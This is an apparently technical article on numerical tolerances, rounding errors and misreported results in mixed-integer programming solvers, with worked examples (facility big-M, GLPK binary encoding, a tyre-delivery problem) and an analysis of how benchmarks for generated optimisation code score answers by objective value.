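| Largest absolute deviation at most 10⁻⁵ | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| NumPy's isclose, default settings | rejects | accepts (wrong) | rejects (wrong) | accepts | rejects |
| Python's math.isclose, default settings | rejects | rejects | rejects (wrong) | rejects (wrong) | rejects |
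| Mean deviation at most 0.001 | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts (wrong) |
| Absolute test after rounding | accepts (wrong) | accepts (wrong) | accepts | accepts | accepts (wrong) |

### Large coefficients and small deviations

The first test in the table gives the right verdict on every example, but it looks only at the variables. It can miss a tiny deviation that the model magnifies, usually through a big-M constraint, which has the form

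y ≤ M·z.

Here z is 1 if a facility is open and 0 if it is closed, y is the amount the facility supplies, and M is a number large enough not to limit how much an open facility can supply.

Suppose M is 1,000,000, opening the facility costs 1,000, and customers need 10 units. The intended solution sets z = 1 and costs 1,000. But z = 0.00001 also satisfies the constraint, since 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, and the opening cost is then only 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the integrality test counts this z as 0, which means the facility is closed, even though it supplies all 10 units.

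If M is 10 instead, the same z allows y to be at most 0.0001, so the facility has to open properly to supply 10 units, and the cost is 1,000 again. The tolerance that allowed a false answer in the first model is harmless in this one.

The general rule takes one step. A facility that counts as closed has z ≤ ε, so

y ≤ M·z ≤ ε·M.

The product ε·M must therefore be smaller than δ, the smallest meaningful amount of y. If the facility supplies whole units, δ is 1, and a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁵ requires M to be below 100,000. Strictly, the solver's feasibility tolerance τ lets y go slightly higher, so the condition is ε·M + τ < δ.

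M also has a lower limit. It must be at least as large as the most that an open facility could supply, or the constraint will exclude valid solutions. Ignoring τ, a suitable M exists only if

(largest useful y) / δ < 1/ε.

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the largest amount has to be less than 100,000 times the smallest. Switching from kilograms to tonnes won't help, because it shrinks both amounts by the same factor.

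Leaks can also add up across facilities. With M = 1,000,000, a hundred closed facilities could each supply 10 units, or 1,000 in total, for a combined opening cost of 1. If N facilities all serve the same customers, the safe condition is N·ε·M < δ.

In an example from Gurobi's documentation with the same M of 1,000,000, 9.999 units flow through a connection that nobody has paid to open. If the modeller knows that the flow never exceeds 1,000, setting M to 1,000 reduces that flow to about 0.01 units. *Big M and Integrality Tolerance* has a more extreme case, in which M is 10¹⁰ and a value of 10⁻⁶ lets a closed warehouse ship 10,000 units.

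Real models contain coefficients of this size. Makhorin (2007), who wrote the free solver GLPK, answered a user whose model had a coefficient of 4,878,963.5. He calculated that, at GLPK's default tolerance of 10⁻⁵, this coefficient produced an error of about 48.8 in the constraint, the same figure the solver had reported. He suggested trying a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which would reduce the error to about 0.05, but thought rewriting the model without such large coefficients would be far more reliable.

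A quick search for large numbers in the code may miss the problem, because a chain of small coefficients can have the same effect as one large one. Six linked constraints, each with a coefficient of 10, together multiply a deviation by 1,000,000, as a single M of that size would. Gurobi warns against replacing a large coefficient with such a chain.

Checking the constraints against the returned values doesn't expose the error either. With z = 0.00001 and y = 10, the big-M constraint holds. It fails only once z is rounded to 0, because it then requires 10 ≤ 0.

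### Trickle flow

A continuous variable can take a sizeable value even though its yes-or-no variable counts as zero. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus*, the manual entry for a solver setting, calls this a trickle flow and describes it as probably the best-known side effect of integer variables that are not exactly whole.

Lowering the integrality tolerance to Gurobi's minimum, 10⁻⁹, would reduce the leak in the facility example from 10 units to 0.001. But Gurobi says that lower tolerances often slow the solver considerably and often have limited success.

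The manual instead recommends IntegralityFocus, which is off by default. When it is set to 1, the solver tries to find solutions that remain feasible, or nearly so, after every integer variable is rounded to a whole number. This addresses the cause of the trickle flow, since rounding z to 0 would make the closed facility's 10 units a clear violation. Gurobi expects violations to become much rarer and smaller with this setting, but says the solver will be somewhat slower and won't always succeed. A grader therefore can't treat IntegralityFocus=1 in the source code as proof that a solution is sound.

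A modeller can also avoid M by using an indicator constraint, which states directly that if z = 0, then y = 0. Another option is a special ordered set, which limits how many variables in a group may be non-zero. According to Gurobi, both may give more accurate solutions than a big-M constraint but often take longer to solve.

Evidence on very tight tolerances is mixed. For models with coefficients above a million, the older CPLEX manual advises lowering both tolerances and rerunning the solver from the beginning, then setting the integrality tolerance to zero if that is not enough. According to the manual, many models then meet the requirement, and in many others the deviations fall to around 10⁻¹⁵. With deviations that small, even an M of 1,000,000 would let through only a billionth of a unit.

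*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) tested tighter settings in SCIP on numerically difficult problems. Lowering the feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ greatly reduced the errors in the solutions. On six problems, SCIP then either timed out or found a solution that was exactly feasible or could be made so. On two others, its solutions were still slightly infeasible. In another case, the researchers could no longer verify SCIP's result after tightening the tolerance. They explain that a stricter setting can lead the solver into numerically harder parts of the search, which may increase the number of wrong decisions.

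One way to look for a trickle flow is to fix the integer variables at whole numbers and solve again. In the facility example, fixing z at 0 leaves the customers without supplies, so the second solve finds no solution. Tervo (2013) reported in *Glpsol Changing Tolerance*, a post on GLPK's mailing list, that fixing the integer variables gave a "vastly different" solution. A trickle flow would have this effect, but other numerical problems could too.

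Values passed from one solve to a constraint in the next have to be whole. In the Gurobi support thread, the user passed on 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ unchanged, and the solver reported that the second problem had no solution. That failure came from carrying the round-off forward, and it is little evidence of whether the first solution was good.

### An off-by-one answer from GLPK

A small model from 2022 shows how a solver can accept a relaxed solution as an integer one. Henkel (2022), in *One-off error in the MIP solver?*, asked GLPK to write the number 131,072 in binary. The model has 20 yes-or-no variables, x₁ to x₂₀, where xⱼ is worth 2^(j−1). A further variable, e, measures how far the total is from the target:

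minimise e

subject to −e ≤ (x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + … + 524,288x₂₀) − 131,072 ≤ e.

In the correct solution, x₁₈ is 1 and every other x is 0, which gives e = 0 because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. GLPK set the first 17 variables to 1 and the rest to 0. The coefficients of those 17 variables add up to 131,071, but GLPK still reported e = 0.

Lehtila (2022) replied in the same thread with the solution of the relaxation. It had the first 17 variables at 1, for a total of 131,071, and x₁₈ at 0.00000763. This is 1/131,072, so x₁₈ contributed exactly the missing 1:

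131,071 + 131,072 × (1/131,072) = 131,072.

All the constraints held and e was 0, its lowest possible value. The only fractional variable, x₁₈, was within 10⁻⁵ of zero. Lehtila concluded that GLPK had accepted the relaxed solution as the integer optimum without branching. It then apparently rounded x₁₈ down to 0, and the total fell to 131,071.

Henkel had found that the model worked for 131,071, 131,073 and 65,536, which fits the arithmetic. For 65,536, the same pattern would set the first 16 variables to 1 and the next one to 1/65,536, or 0.0000153, which is above the tolerance. For 131,073, x₁₈ would have to contribute 2, so it would be 2/131,072, which is also 0.0000153. For 131,071, the first 17 variables already give the right total. But a relaxation can have many optimal solutions, so the solver may have reached those answers in another way.

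The rule for big-M constraints applies here too, because the model multiplies binary variables by large numbers. The largest coefficient is 524,288, so at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ a deviation in its variable can shift the total by 5.2, while neighbouring answers differ by only 1. At 10⁻⁶ the shift is at most 0.52. GLPK's command-line program had no option for changing the tolerance, so Henkel added one to his own copy. The result was correct with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ or lower.

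Several kinds of grader would accept the wrong answer. Every returned x is exactly 0 or 1, so the answer passes even an integrality test with zero tolerance. The reported objective of 0 is also the correct optimum. GLPK's quality report flagged the solution as low quality, with an error of 1 in one constraint, but a grader that reads only the answer would miss this.

A constraint check catches the error if its tolerance is absolute. As a share of 131,072, an error of 1 is 0.00000763, so a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would let it pass. *State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* (2025) reports the same difficulty in problems where every variable is yes-or-no and every coefficient is a whole number. In one case, SCIP used a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and accepted a solution that was 2 short of a constraint's required total, even though all its variables were exactly 0 or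 1. An absolute tolerance alone did not solve the problem, because raising a variable's value by 2/5,567,264, or about 0.0000004, would make up the shortfall. The researchers kept the tolerance but had the solver round every solution before checking its constraints.

### Whether solvers seek out these solutions

Gurobi acknowledges that its tolerances create a "gray zone" of slightly infeasible solutions that the solver may accept, but adds that it "will not explicitly search for such solutions". Gurobi's entry on IntegralityFocus nevertheless refers to solutions that "exploit integrality tolerances". Fravel and Hildebrand (2026), in *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing*, make a similar complaint about solvers in general.

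Fravel and Hildebrand used Gurobi to look for fractional corner points in the relaxations of some packing models. If a model has none, solving its relaxation is enough to find a whole-number solution. Their program maximises a measure of how fractional the variables are, so the correct result for such a model is zero. Some of the conditions they wanted to test were strict inequalities, which a solver can handle only by requiring a minimum gap. As they made that gap smaller, the solver's tolerances made it easier to get a fractional corner point that does not exist.

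They therefore kept the gap large, at a tenth of the container's width, and accepted that this left their proof incomplete. They also set Gurobi's tolerances to 10⁻⁹, turned on IntegralityFocus, and switched off a heuristic that looks for solutions near the relaxed one, because those solutions may be slightly infeasible.

These accounts are compatible. A solver needs no special routine to find weaknesses in its tolerances, because it already searches for the best objective value among the solutions that those tolerances allow. In the facility example, the leaking solution costs 0.01 and the exactly integral one costs 1,000, so ordinary minimisation will favour the leak if the search finds it. The effect is stronger in Fravel and Hildebrand's program, where the objective itself rewards fractional values.

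In other cases the objective plays no part, and the outcome depends on the algorithm. Gurobi gives the example

x + 10⁸y = −1, with x and y both at least 0,

which has no solution. One algorithm may try x = −1 and correctly report that the problem is infeasible. Another may try y = −10⁻⁸, which is within the feasibility tolerance of zero, and report a solution. In the GLPK case too, no search was necessary, because the first relaxed solution already met the tolerance.

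Gurobi's statement therefore credibly describes how its solver works, but it gives a grader little protection. Gurobi says that users who choose sensible ranges for their variables and constraints can typically ignore tolerances. Fravel and Hildebrand worked on unusually sensitive problems and did not measure how often false solutions appeared, so their experience doesn't show that the fault is common. The risk is greatest in models with large coefficients and a high fixed cost on a yes-or-no decision, where a tiny deviation from a whole number can save a lot of money.

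## Rounding that hides infeasibility

Rounding a relaxed solution can produce a plan that breaks the constraints. If the program tests the constraints before it rounds, or reports the objective value from before rounding, the output looks like an ordinary integer solution.

### The tyre problem

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, print a sample answer to a problem from NL4OPT, a benchmark of optimisation word problems that began as a competition. A company must deliver at least 200 large tyres to remote sites. A cargo plane carries 10 tyres per trip and costs $1,000, while a truck carries 6 and costs $700. The budget is $22,000. Most of the sites have no proper airport, so there can't be more plane trips than truck trips. The company wants to make as few trips as possible. With x plane trips and y truck trips, the problem is:

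minimise x + y

subject to 10x + 6y ≥ 200, 1000x + 700y ≤ 22000 and x ≤ y, with x and y whole numbers of at least 0.

The mathematical model in the sample answer omits the integer requirement, although the prompt asked for each variable's type. The code after it declares both variables as integers, but a program that followed the written model exactly would have solved the relaxation.

The relaxation gives x = y = 12.5, a total of 25 trips. Even fractional trips can't do better, because

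8(x + y) = (10x + 6y) + 2(y − x) ≥ 200.

A total of 25 trips requires 10x + 6y = 200 and x = y, so x and y must both be 12.5. With whole trips, the total must be at least 26. Two plans achieve this, one with 11 plane trips and 15 truck trips and the other with 12 and 14.

Neither plan is a rounding of the relaxed solution, which can only go to 12 or 13 for each variable. All four of those combinations fail:

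| Plane trips | Truck trips | Total trips | Tyres | Cost | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 192 | $20,400 | 8 tyres short |
| 12 | 13 | 25 | 198 | $21,100 | 2 tyres short |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 208 | $22,100 | $100 over budget |
| 13 | 12 | 25 | 202 | $21,400 | More plane trips than truck trips |

Python's round() takes exact halves to the nearest even number, so it returns 12 and 12. That total of 24 appears to beat the true optimum by two trips. Rounding halves up gives 13 and 13. The total of 26 matches the true optimum, but the company can't afford the plan. A grader that compares only the totals would accept it.

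Some of these violations are small. The plan with 12 and 13 trips is 1% short of the required tyres, and the plan with 13 and 13 is less than 0.5% over budget. A grader that allows a 1% error in each constraint would accept both.

In a thesis on search heuristics for SCIP, Berthold proved that 44 of 129 test problems had no feasible rounding of the relaxed solution. He used RENS, which limits every integer variable to the whole numbers just below and above its relaxed value and then searches the combinations. RENS found a feasible rounding for 82 problems, reaching the true optimum for 23 of them, and ran out of time on the other three. These were standard test problems for solvers, so the proportion could be different for the word problems in a benchmark.

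### Checking and reporting in the wrong order

This invented program checks the relaxed solution and then rounds it:

```
x, y = 12.5, 12.5          # from the relaxation
valid = 10*x + 6*y >= 200 and 1000*x + 700*y <= 22000 and x <= y
x, y = round(x), round(y)
print(valid, x, y, x + y)
```

The program prints `True 12 12 24`. The check was correct for 12.5 trips of each kind, but the program never repeated it for the plan it printed.

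A program can also round the variables but still report the objective value from before rounding. Suppose it detects that 12 and 12 is infeasible, adds two truck trips to get a valid plan, and then prints the solver's objective of 25. The plan is one of the two optimal ones, but the printed total is one trip too low. The table shows how the order of the steps affects the output.

| Steps | Plan | Reported total | Result |
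|---|---|---|---|
| Check, round, recompute the total | 12 and 12 | 24 | Invalid plan |
| Check, round, keep the old total | 12 and 12 | 25 | Invalid plan, and the total doesn't match it |
| Round, repair, keep the old total | 12 and 14 | 25 | Valid plan, but the total is too low |
| Round, check | None | None | The program correctly rejects 12 and 12 |
| Round, repair, check, recompute the total | 12 and 14 | 26 | Correct |

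A grader that uses the true optimum of 26 as its reference can reject 24 and 25 as impossible. If its reference is only the best solution found within a time limit, the false total can pass as an improvement, and so can a reported bound.

Gurobi has no option to round its answers automatically, because in many models this could make the solution infeasible. When Sagnik asked for such an option in *Tolerances for Floating Point numbers under Integer Relaxation*, the official reply was that even tiny roundings sometimes affect feasibility or optimality. A reply in another support thread, *Why does Gurobi return non-integral values for integer/binary variables?*, rightly recommends rounding the values by hand and then checking whether the whole-number solution is feasible.

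### Truncation with int()

Python's int() drops the decimals, so it can make a correct integer solution wrong. In *Issue with binary variables*, Mirna asked why Gurobi had returned 0.99999902 for a binary variable. That value is about 0.000001 from 1, well within Gurobi's default tolerance, but int() would turn it into 0 and reverse the decision.

In the tyre problem, a solver might return the optimal plan as 11.9999999 plane trips and 14.0000001 truck trips. Python's int() turns these into 11 and 14, which carry only 194 tyres. The total is then 25 trips, the same as for the relaxation. An auditor who saw only this output might conclude that the program had ignored the integer requirement, although it had solved the integer program correctly and made a mistake in the last line.

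Truncation can only lower the value of a positive variable. In a minimisation problem with positive costs, the error therefore makes the result look better than it is, unless someone checks the constraints. Truncation moves negative values towards zero, so −101.99999999999999 becomes −101.

Julia raises an error in this case. In the forum thread *JuMP, GLPK integer decision variable value tolerance*, GLPK returned that same negative number for an integer variable, and Int64() failed because the value was not exactly whole. The error is inconvenient, but it shows the programmer that the value needs rounding. In Python, the conversion truncates the value without warning, and so does astype(int) on a NumPy array.

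Replacing int() with round() fixes 11.9999999 but also turns 12.5 into 12, so the integrality test still has to come first.

### Slack variables and clipping

A slack variable represents the difference between the two sides of a constraint. Modellers also use one to let a constraint fail at a price. In the tyre problem, a variable s could stand for missing tyres:

minimise x + y + p·s

subject to 10x + 6y + s ≥ 200, with s ≥ 0 and the other constraints unchanged.

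The penalty for each missing tyre, measured in trips, is p. If p is 0.2, the best choice is 12 plane trips and 13 truck trips, with s = 2 missing tyres. This costs 25 + 0.4 = 25.4, less than the 26 for a valid plan. If the program then prints only x + y, the result is again 25. Both variables are whole numbers and the solver has found the true optimum of the altered model, so neither an integrality test nor a check of the solver's status catches the error.

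The penalty has to be large enough to rule this out. The plan with 12 and 13 trips has an objective value of 25 + 2p, which is worse than a valid plan's only if p is above 0.5. If p is below 0.125, the objective is lowest with no trips and a penalty for all 200 missing tyres.

A program can also hide a rounding error with a slack variable, s. After rounding to 12 and 12, it can set s to 8 so that the altered constraint holds exactly (120 + 72 + 8 = 200). A grader that checks the constraints in the submitted model will find no violation, so it has to use the constraints from the original problem, which don't contain s.

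Such variables are legitimate when the problem allows constraints to fail. Pseudo-Boolean competitions, where every variable is yes-or-no and every coefficient is a whole number, include categories with "soft" constraints. *State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* models each soft constraint with a yes-or-no variable that can be 1 only if the constraint holds. The objective is to make as many of these variables as possible equal 1, so every failure lowers the score. In the tyre problem, the company must transport at least 200 tyres, so that constraint is not soft.

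Clipping, which forces a number back within its limits, can hide a violation too:

```
x, y = 13, 13
cost = min(1000*x + 700*y, 22000)      # keep within budget
print("within budget:", cost <= 22000)
```

This prints `within budget: True`, although the trips cost $22,100. The code has changed the calculated cost and left the plan as it was.

Clipping a variable to satisfy one constraint can break another. The plan with 13 plane trips and 12 truck trips carries enough tyres but has too many plane trips. Reducing the plane trips to 12 to match the truck trips fixes that, but leaves the plan 8 tyres short. A program that rechecks only the constraint it has just repaired will miss the new violation. Clipping is harmless for round-off, such as replacing −0.0000000001 with 0, provided the program checks all the constraints afterwards.

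### When rounding is safe

Rounding the output of a real integer solve is usually safe, and for some problems this can be proved in advance. Take a constraint a·x ≥ b with integer variables, integer coefficients and an integer b. Suppose the solver's solution x has every variable within ε of an integer and violates the constraint by at most ε, and let x̄ be the rounded solution.

Rounding moves each variable by at most ε, so it changes the left-hand side by at most ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, written Σ|a|. Therefore

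a·x̄ ≥ a·x − ε·Σ|a| ≥ b − ε·(Σ|a| + 1).

Both a·x̄ and b are whole numbers, so if a·x̄ is less than b, it is less by at least 1. That is impossible if

ε·(Σ|a| + 1) < 1.

Under this condition, the rounded solution satisfies the constraint exactly. The same argument works for ≤ constraints, and for equalities if each is treated as a ≤ and a ≥ constraint. If the solver has a separate feasibility tolerance τ, the condition becomes ε·Σ|a| + τ < 1.

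In the tyre problem, the budget constraint has the largest coefficients, with Σ|a| = 1,700. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the left side of the condition is 0.017, far below 1, so any solution that meets this tolerance will still be valid after correct rounding. Dividing the budget constraint by 100 to get 10x + 7y ≤ 220 would reduce Σ|a| to 17, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ on this constraint would then allow overspending by a tenth of a cent instead of a thousandth of a cent.

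The relaxed solution is 0.5 from a whole number in both variables, so the condition gives no protection. For the tyre constraint, Σ|a| is 16, so rounding can change the total by at most 0.5 × 16 = 8. The relaxed plan carries exactly the required 200 tyres, and rounding both variables down leaves it 8 short.

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the condition holds as long as the absolute coefficients in a constraint add up to less than 99,999. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Henkel's model for writing 131,072 in binary, the coefficients of the yes-or-no variables add up to 1,048,575. Even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 1.05, which is too large to guarantee a correct result, yet Henkel got one. A grader should therefore use the bound to decide whether rounding is certain to be safe. If it isn't, a direct check will show whether the rounded solution is valid.

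Fractional coefficients must first be scaled to whole numbers. Multiplying 0.5x + 0.25y ≥ 3 by 4 gives 2x + y ≥ 12, but it also makes the permitted violation four times as large. The argument fails if a constraint contains a continuous variable, because the left-hand side no longer has to be a whole number. This is why rounding can expose a violation, however small, in a big-M constraint.

### The SCIP pseudo-Boolean case

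Rounding a variable that is almost an integer can break a constraint. While preparing for the 2024 pseudo-Boolean competition, SCIP's developers found that the solver had accepted a false solution that was 2 short of a constraint's required total. The instance, normalized-prob3, is a single equation with 52 yes-or-no variables and a right-hand side of 5,842,800, and it has no solution. An absolute tolerance was not enough to prevent the error, because a tiny increase in the variable with the coefficient 5,567,264 makes up the shortfall, and rounding that variable afterwards brings the shortfall back.

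*State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* derives the same safe-rounding condition in the form

ε < 1 / (Σ|a| + 1).

For this instance, the largest coefficient alone requires a tolerance below about 0.00000018. The developers considered basing the tolerance on the size of the numbers in each problem. Files in the competition's format include the number of bits, s, needed to hold the sum of the absolute values of the integers in any constraint. A tolerance below 2⁻ˢ guarantees safe rounding, assuming the solver calculates the totals precisely enough.

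This quickly becomes impractical. SCIP accepts problems with s up to 49, for which the tolerance would have to be below 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. That is only eight times the distance between 1 and the next larger double-precision number, so ordinary round-off could cause the solver to reject exactly correct solutions.

The developers therefore chose to round each candidate solution before checking it, and to continue the search if the rounded version fails. With this change and the absolute tolerance, FiberSCIP, the parallel version of the solver, used 20 processor cores to prove that normalized-prob3 has no solution. For the four competition instances with s above 49, the team adapted a search heuristic to calculate entirely in integers, and the heuristic found a solution to one of them.

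A grader can copy this order without knowing the solver's tolerance. It works especially well for pseudo-Boolean problems because they have no continuous variables. In a mixed problem, rounding the integer variables may leave the continuous ones slightly wrong, even though a small adjustment would make the solution valid. *GPU-Accelerated Primal Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming* (2025) handles this by solving a final linear program for the continuous variables once the integer variables are fixed.

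### Variable locks

The safe-rounding condition covers small deviations. For larger ones, solvers use variable locks to judge which way they can round. In *Constraint Integer Programming*, Achterberg defines a constraint as a down-lock on a variable if lowering the variable could break the constraint, and as an up-lock if raising it could. Solvers can always lower a variable that has no down-locks without breaking a constraint, as long as it doesn't fall below its lower limit.

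In a linear constraint of the form a·x ≤ b, a positive coefficient is an up-lock and a negative one is a down-lock. The reverse is true for a·x ≥ b, so anyone counting locks has to check the direction of each inequality.

In the tyre problem, the tyre constraint locks both variables downwards and the budget locks both upwards. The airport constraint, x ≤ y, locks plane trips (x) upwards and truck trips (y) downwards. Plane trips therefore have one down-lock and two up-locks, and truck trips have two down-locks and one up-lock, so rounding either variable in either direction can violate a constraint.

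Rounding a variable against its lock may violate the constraint. Witzig and Gleixner (2019), in *Conflict-Driven Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a violation is certain if the constraint is tight, meaning that it holds with nothing to spare. At 12.5 trips of each kind, the tyre and airport constraints are both tight. Rounding x down violates the tyre constraint, rounding x up violates the airport constraint, and rounding y down violates both. The only safe first step is to round y up to 13, but then rounding x down leaves the plan 2 tyres short and rounding x up puts it $100 over budget.

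Berthold describes three SCIP heuristics that use locks. Simple Rounding rounds a variable only in a direction with no locks, so it stops at once on the tyre problem. The second, Rounding, allows temporary violations and tries to repair them with later roundings. It would first round x down, because x has more up-locks than down-locks. That leaves 195 tyres, so it would round y up to 13, which gives 198. With no fractional variables left, it checks the constraints a final time and rejects the plan. The third, Shifting, can also change variables that are already whole, so it could raise y again to 14 and reach the optimal plan.

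Lock counts are a crude guide because they ignore how much rounding affects each constraint. *PUSH* (2022), a paper on another rounding heuristic, argues that a solver should also consider how much room each constraint has left and how large the coefficients are. In the tyre problem, the budget is an up-lock on x, but the relaxed plan leaves $750 unspent, and rounding x up adds only half a plane trip, which costs $500. That fits the budget if y stays at 12.5. Rounding y up as well would bring the added cost to $850, which exceeds the $750 available.

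Rounding in the direction that improves the objective is riskier. In the tyre problem, this means rounding both variables down, which gives the best total but the largest shortage. Witzig and Gleixner use a similar rule in one of their heuristics. They call the point it aims for overly optimistic and note that it usually violates the constraints. This is harmless inside a solver, which discards infeasible candidates.

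### Rounding with a guarantee

In some problems, every variable has a direction in which it can be rounded without breaking a constraint. In vertex cover, each edge requires x_u + x_v ≥ 1 for its two endpoints, so raising a variable cannot break a constraint. The variables have down-locks but no up-locks, so rounding every fraction up always gives a valid cover, though possibly a large one.

A better rule is to choose every vertex whose relaxed value is at least ½ and leave out the rest. Each edge has two values that add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, and the rule covers every edge. Rounding a value of ½ or more up to 1 at most doubles it, while all the other values fall to 0. The cover is therefore at most twice the relaxed total, which in turn is no larger than the true optimum:

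size of the cover ≤ 2 × relaxed total ≤ 2 × optimum.

On the triangle, every relaxed value is ½, so the rule chooses all three vertices. The optimum is 2, so a cover of 3 is within the guarantee. The rule has to choose vertices whose value is exactly ½, or the cover would again be empty.

Solver tolerances can cause a similar failure. Two endpoints with values of 0.4999999 add up to 0.9999998, which passes a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but neither endpoint meets the rule's threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 fixes this and weakens the guarantee only slightly, from 2 to 1/0.49, or about 2.04.

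*Heuristics with Performance Guarantees for the Minimum Number of Matches Problem* (2017) applies the same approach to an industrial problem, looking for the fewest pairings of hot and cold streams in a heat recovery network. It solves relaxations, whose solutions typically break the original constraints, and rounds those solutions to feasible ones. One of its methods adds pairings one at a time and uses a linear program to test whether the network is feasible yet.

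The guarantee applies to the rounded solution, so a program has to report that solution's value, which is 3 for the triangle. The relaxed total of 1.5 is still a useful lower bound, since it proves that every cover needs at least two vertices, but the program has to label it as a bound. A program that returns all three vertices with a total of 1.5 has found a valid cover but misreported its total.

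## Graders that compare only the objective value

Many benchmarks of generated optimisation code store one number per problem, the optimal objective value. The grader runs the submitted program and compares its objective value with the stored one. A relaxed answer therefore passes whenever its value is close enough to the integer optimum, even if variables that should be integers are fractional.

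### Why benchmarks store one number

NL4OPT originally gave a mathematical model as the reference answer for each problem but no optimal value, so researchers could not automatically check a program's result. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ORLM*, needed such a check for the open models they were training to write optimisation code. They used GPT-4 to turn the reference models into programs, then calculated, checked and stored the optimal values. A submission counts as correct if its value matches any optimum stored for the problem. Huang and colleagues say this makes grading fully automatic and leaves more freedom in how to model a problem.

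Comparing the models themselves would be much harder, because two correct models of the same problem can have different variables and constraints. According to *OptMATH* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), how to determine whether two formulations are exactly equivalent is an open research question. Comparing solutions can also fail, because a grader that stored only one of the tyre problem's two optimal plans would reject the other, although both take 26 trips.

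Single numbers are also easy to collect. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the reference programs for 3,000 of Huang and colleagues' training examples to get the optimal values. They discarded the programs and the reasoning behind them, and trained a model on only the problem descriptions and values.

A stored value can be wrong, however. Huang and colleagues reviewed their generated training data by hand and found that 70% of the examples made by one method and 75% of those made by the other were correct. If a reference program fails to declare a variable as an integer, the stored value is the optimum of the relaxation, and the grader will reject a correct integer program whenever the integer optimum is different.

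### When a relaxed answer passes

Let v be the stored integer optimum and r the optimum of the relaxation. A grader with a relative tolerance τ accepts r if

|r − v| / |v| ≤ τ.

The left-hand side is the relative integrality gap, so if the rest of the model is right, a relaxed answer passes exactly when this gap is within the tolerance. If the gap is zero, the answer passes at any tolerance.

Two published examples have small gaps between the integer optimum and the relaxed one. Guan and colleagues use the first to introduce the task. A golf course must carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries four guests and a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. The answer is 29 carts, for instance 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts. The linear relaxation gives 17.14 golf carts and 11.43 pull carts, a total of 28.57.

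The second comes from IndustryOR, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of industrial problems, and Chen and colleagues reprint it. A factory must make 2,000 units of a product on up to four machines, each with a set-up cost, a cost per unit and a maximum output. The best plan makes 1,200 units on machine C and 800 on machine A, for 37,000 yuan. Machine A could make 900 units and costs 1,000 yuan to set up. If the set-up decision can be fractional, the solution includes 8/9 of machine A's set-up, at a cost of 888.89 yuan, which lowers the total to 36,888.89 yuan.

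The table adds three problems from earlier sections.

| Problem | Relaxed optimum | Integer optimum | Relative gap | Tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover on a path | 1 | 1 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| Four machines | 36,888.89 | 37,000 | 0.30% | fails | passes | passes |
| Golf carts | 28.57 | 29 | 1.48% | fails | fails | passes |
| Tyres | 25 | 26 | 3.85% | fails | fails | passes |
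| Vertex cover on a triangle | 1.5 | 2 | 25% | fails | fails | fails |

Under a relative tolerance, the same absolute gap is more likely to pass when the optimum is large. A gap of half a unit passes a 5% tolerance once the optimum reaches 10, a 1% tolerance once it reaches 50, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ once it reaches 500,000. A benchmark with large objective values can therefore accept some relaxed answers even under a strict tolerance.

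The gap is zero for some kinds of problem because their relaxations always have a whole-number optimal solution. Examples include assigning workers to jobs, and shipping goods from factories to shops when all supplies and demands are whole numbers. Lu and colleagues' problem generators include both kinds. To check their training data, they solved each original problem and a second model reconstructed from its written description, and kept the example only if the optimal values agreed. They acknowledge that different problems can share an optimal value, although a manual check of 1% of the data found 99.6% of that sample accurate.

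A very strict tolerance can also reject valid solutions. With its default stopping gap of 0.01%, HiGHS may return a valid solution with an objective value of 1,000,050 when the minimum is 1,000,000. A grader with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would reject that solution, yet it would accept a relaxed answer on any problem where the relaxation has the same optimal value as the integer problem.

### Scoring rules in recent work

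The rules differ in both their tolerances and their treatment of variable types.

| Work | Purpose | Condition on the value | Variable types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Benchmark | Matches any stored optimum | Not checked |
| Lu and colleagues | Benchmark | Difference divided by (size of stored value + 1) is below 10⁻⁶ | Integer or continuous version may match |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmark | Relative error below 10⁻⁶ | Errors ignored |
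| Chen and colleagues | Training | Absolute error at most 0.01 | Bonus for binary variables in the second stage |
| Liu and colleagues | Benchmark | Error below 10⁻⁶ | Integer or continuous version may match, except on their own benchmark |
| Guan and colleagues | Training | Absolute or relative error below 10⁻⁴ | Not checked |
| Guan and colleagues | Benchmark | Absolute or relative error at most 0.05 | Not checked |

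Lu and colleagues' rule is

|y_pred − y_label| / (|y_label| + 1) < 10⁻⁶,

where y_pred is the submission's optimal value and y_label the stored one. Adding 1 prevents division by zero when the stored value is zero. The rule for variable types matters more here. A submission passes if its optimum matches the stored value under either assumption, with the variables as integers or as continuous quantities. Lu and colleagues call this a "rule-based substitution approach", but their description does not explain whether the grader changes all the variables together or one at a time.

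Suppose a program for the tyre problem leaves out the integer types and reports 25 trips. The same model with integer variables gives 26, which matches the stored value, so the program passes. A relaxed answer can pass this way however far it is from the integer one. The triangle's 1.5 fails a 5% tolerance, but it would pass here because the integer version of the model gives 2.

Liu and colleagues adopted this rule for the existing benchmarks. They describe the error limit of 10⁻⁶ as relative in the main text and absolute in the appendix. For MIND-Bench, their own set of 69 problems, they dropped the substitution because they considered the variable types unambiguous.

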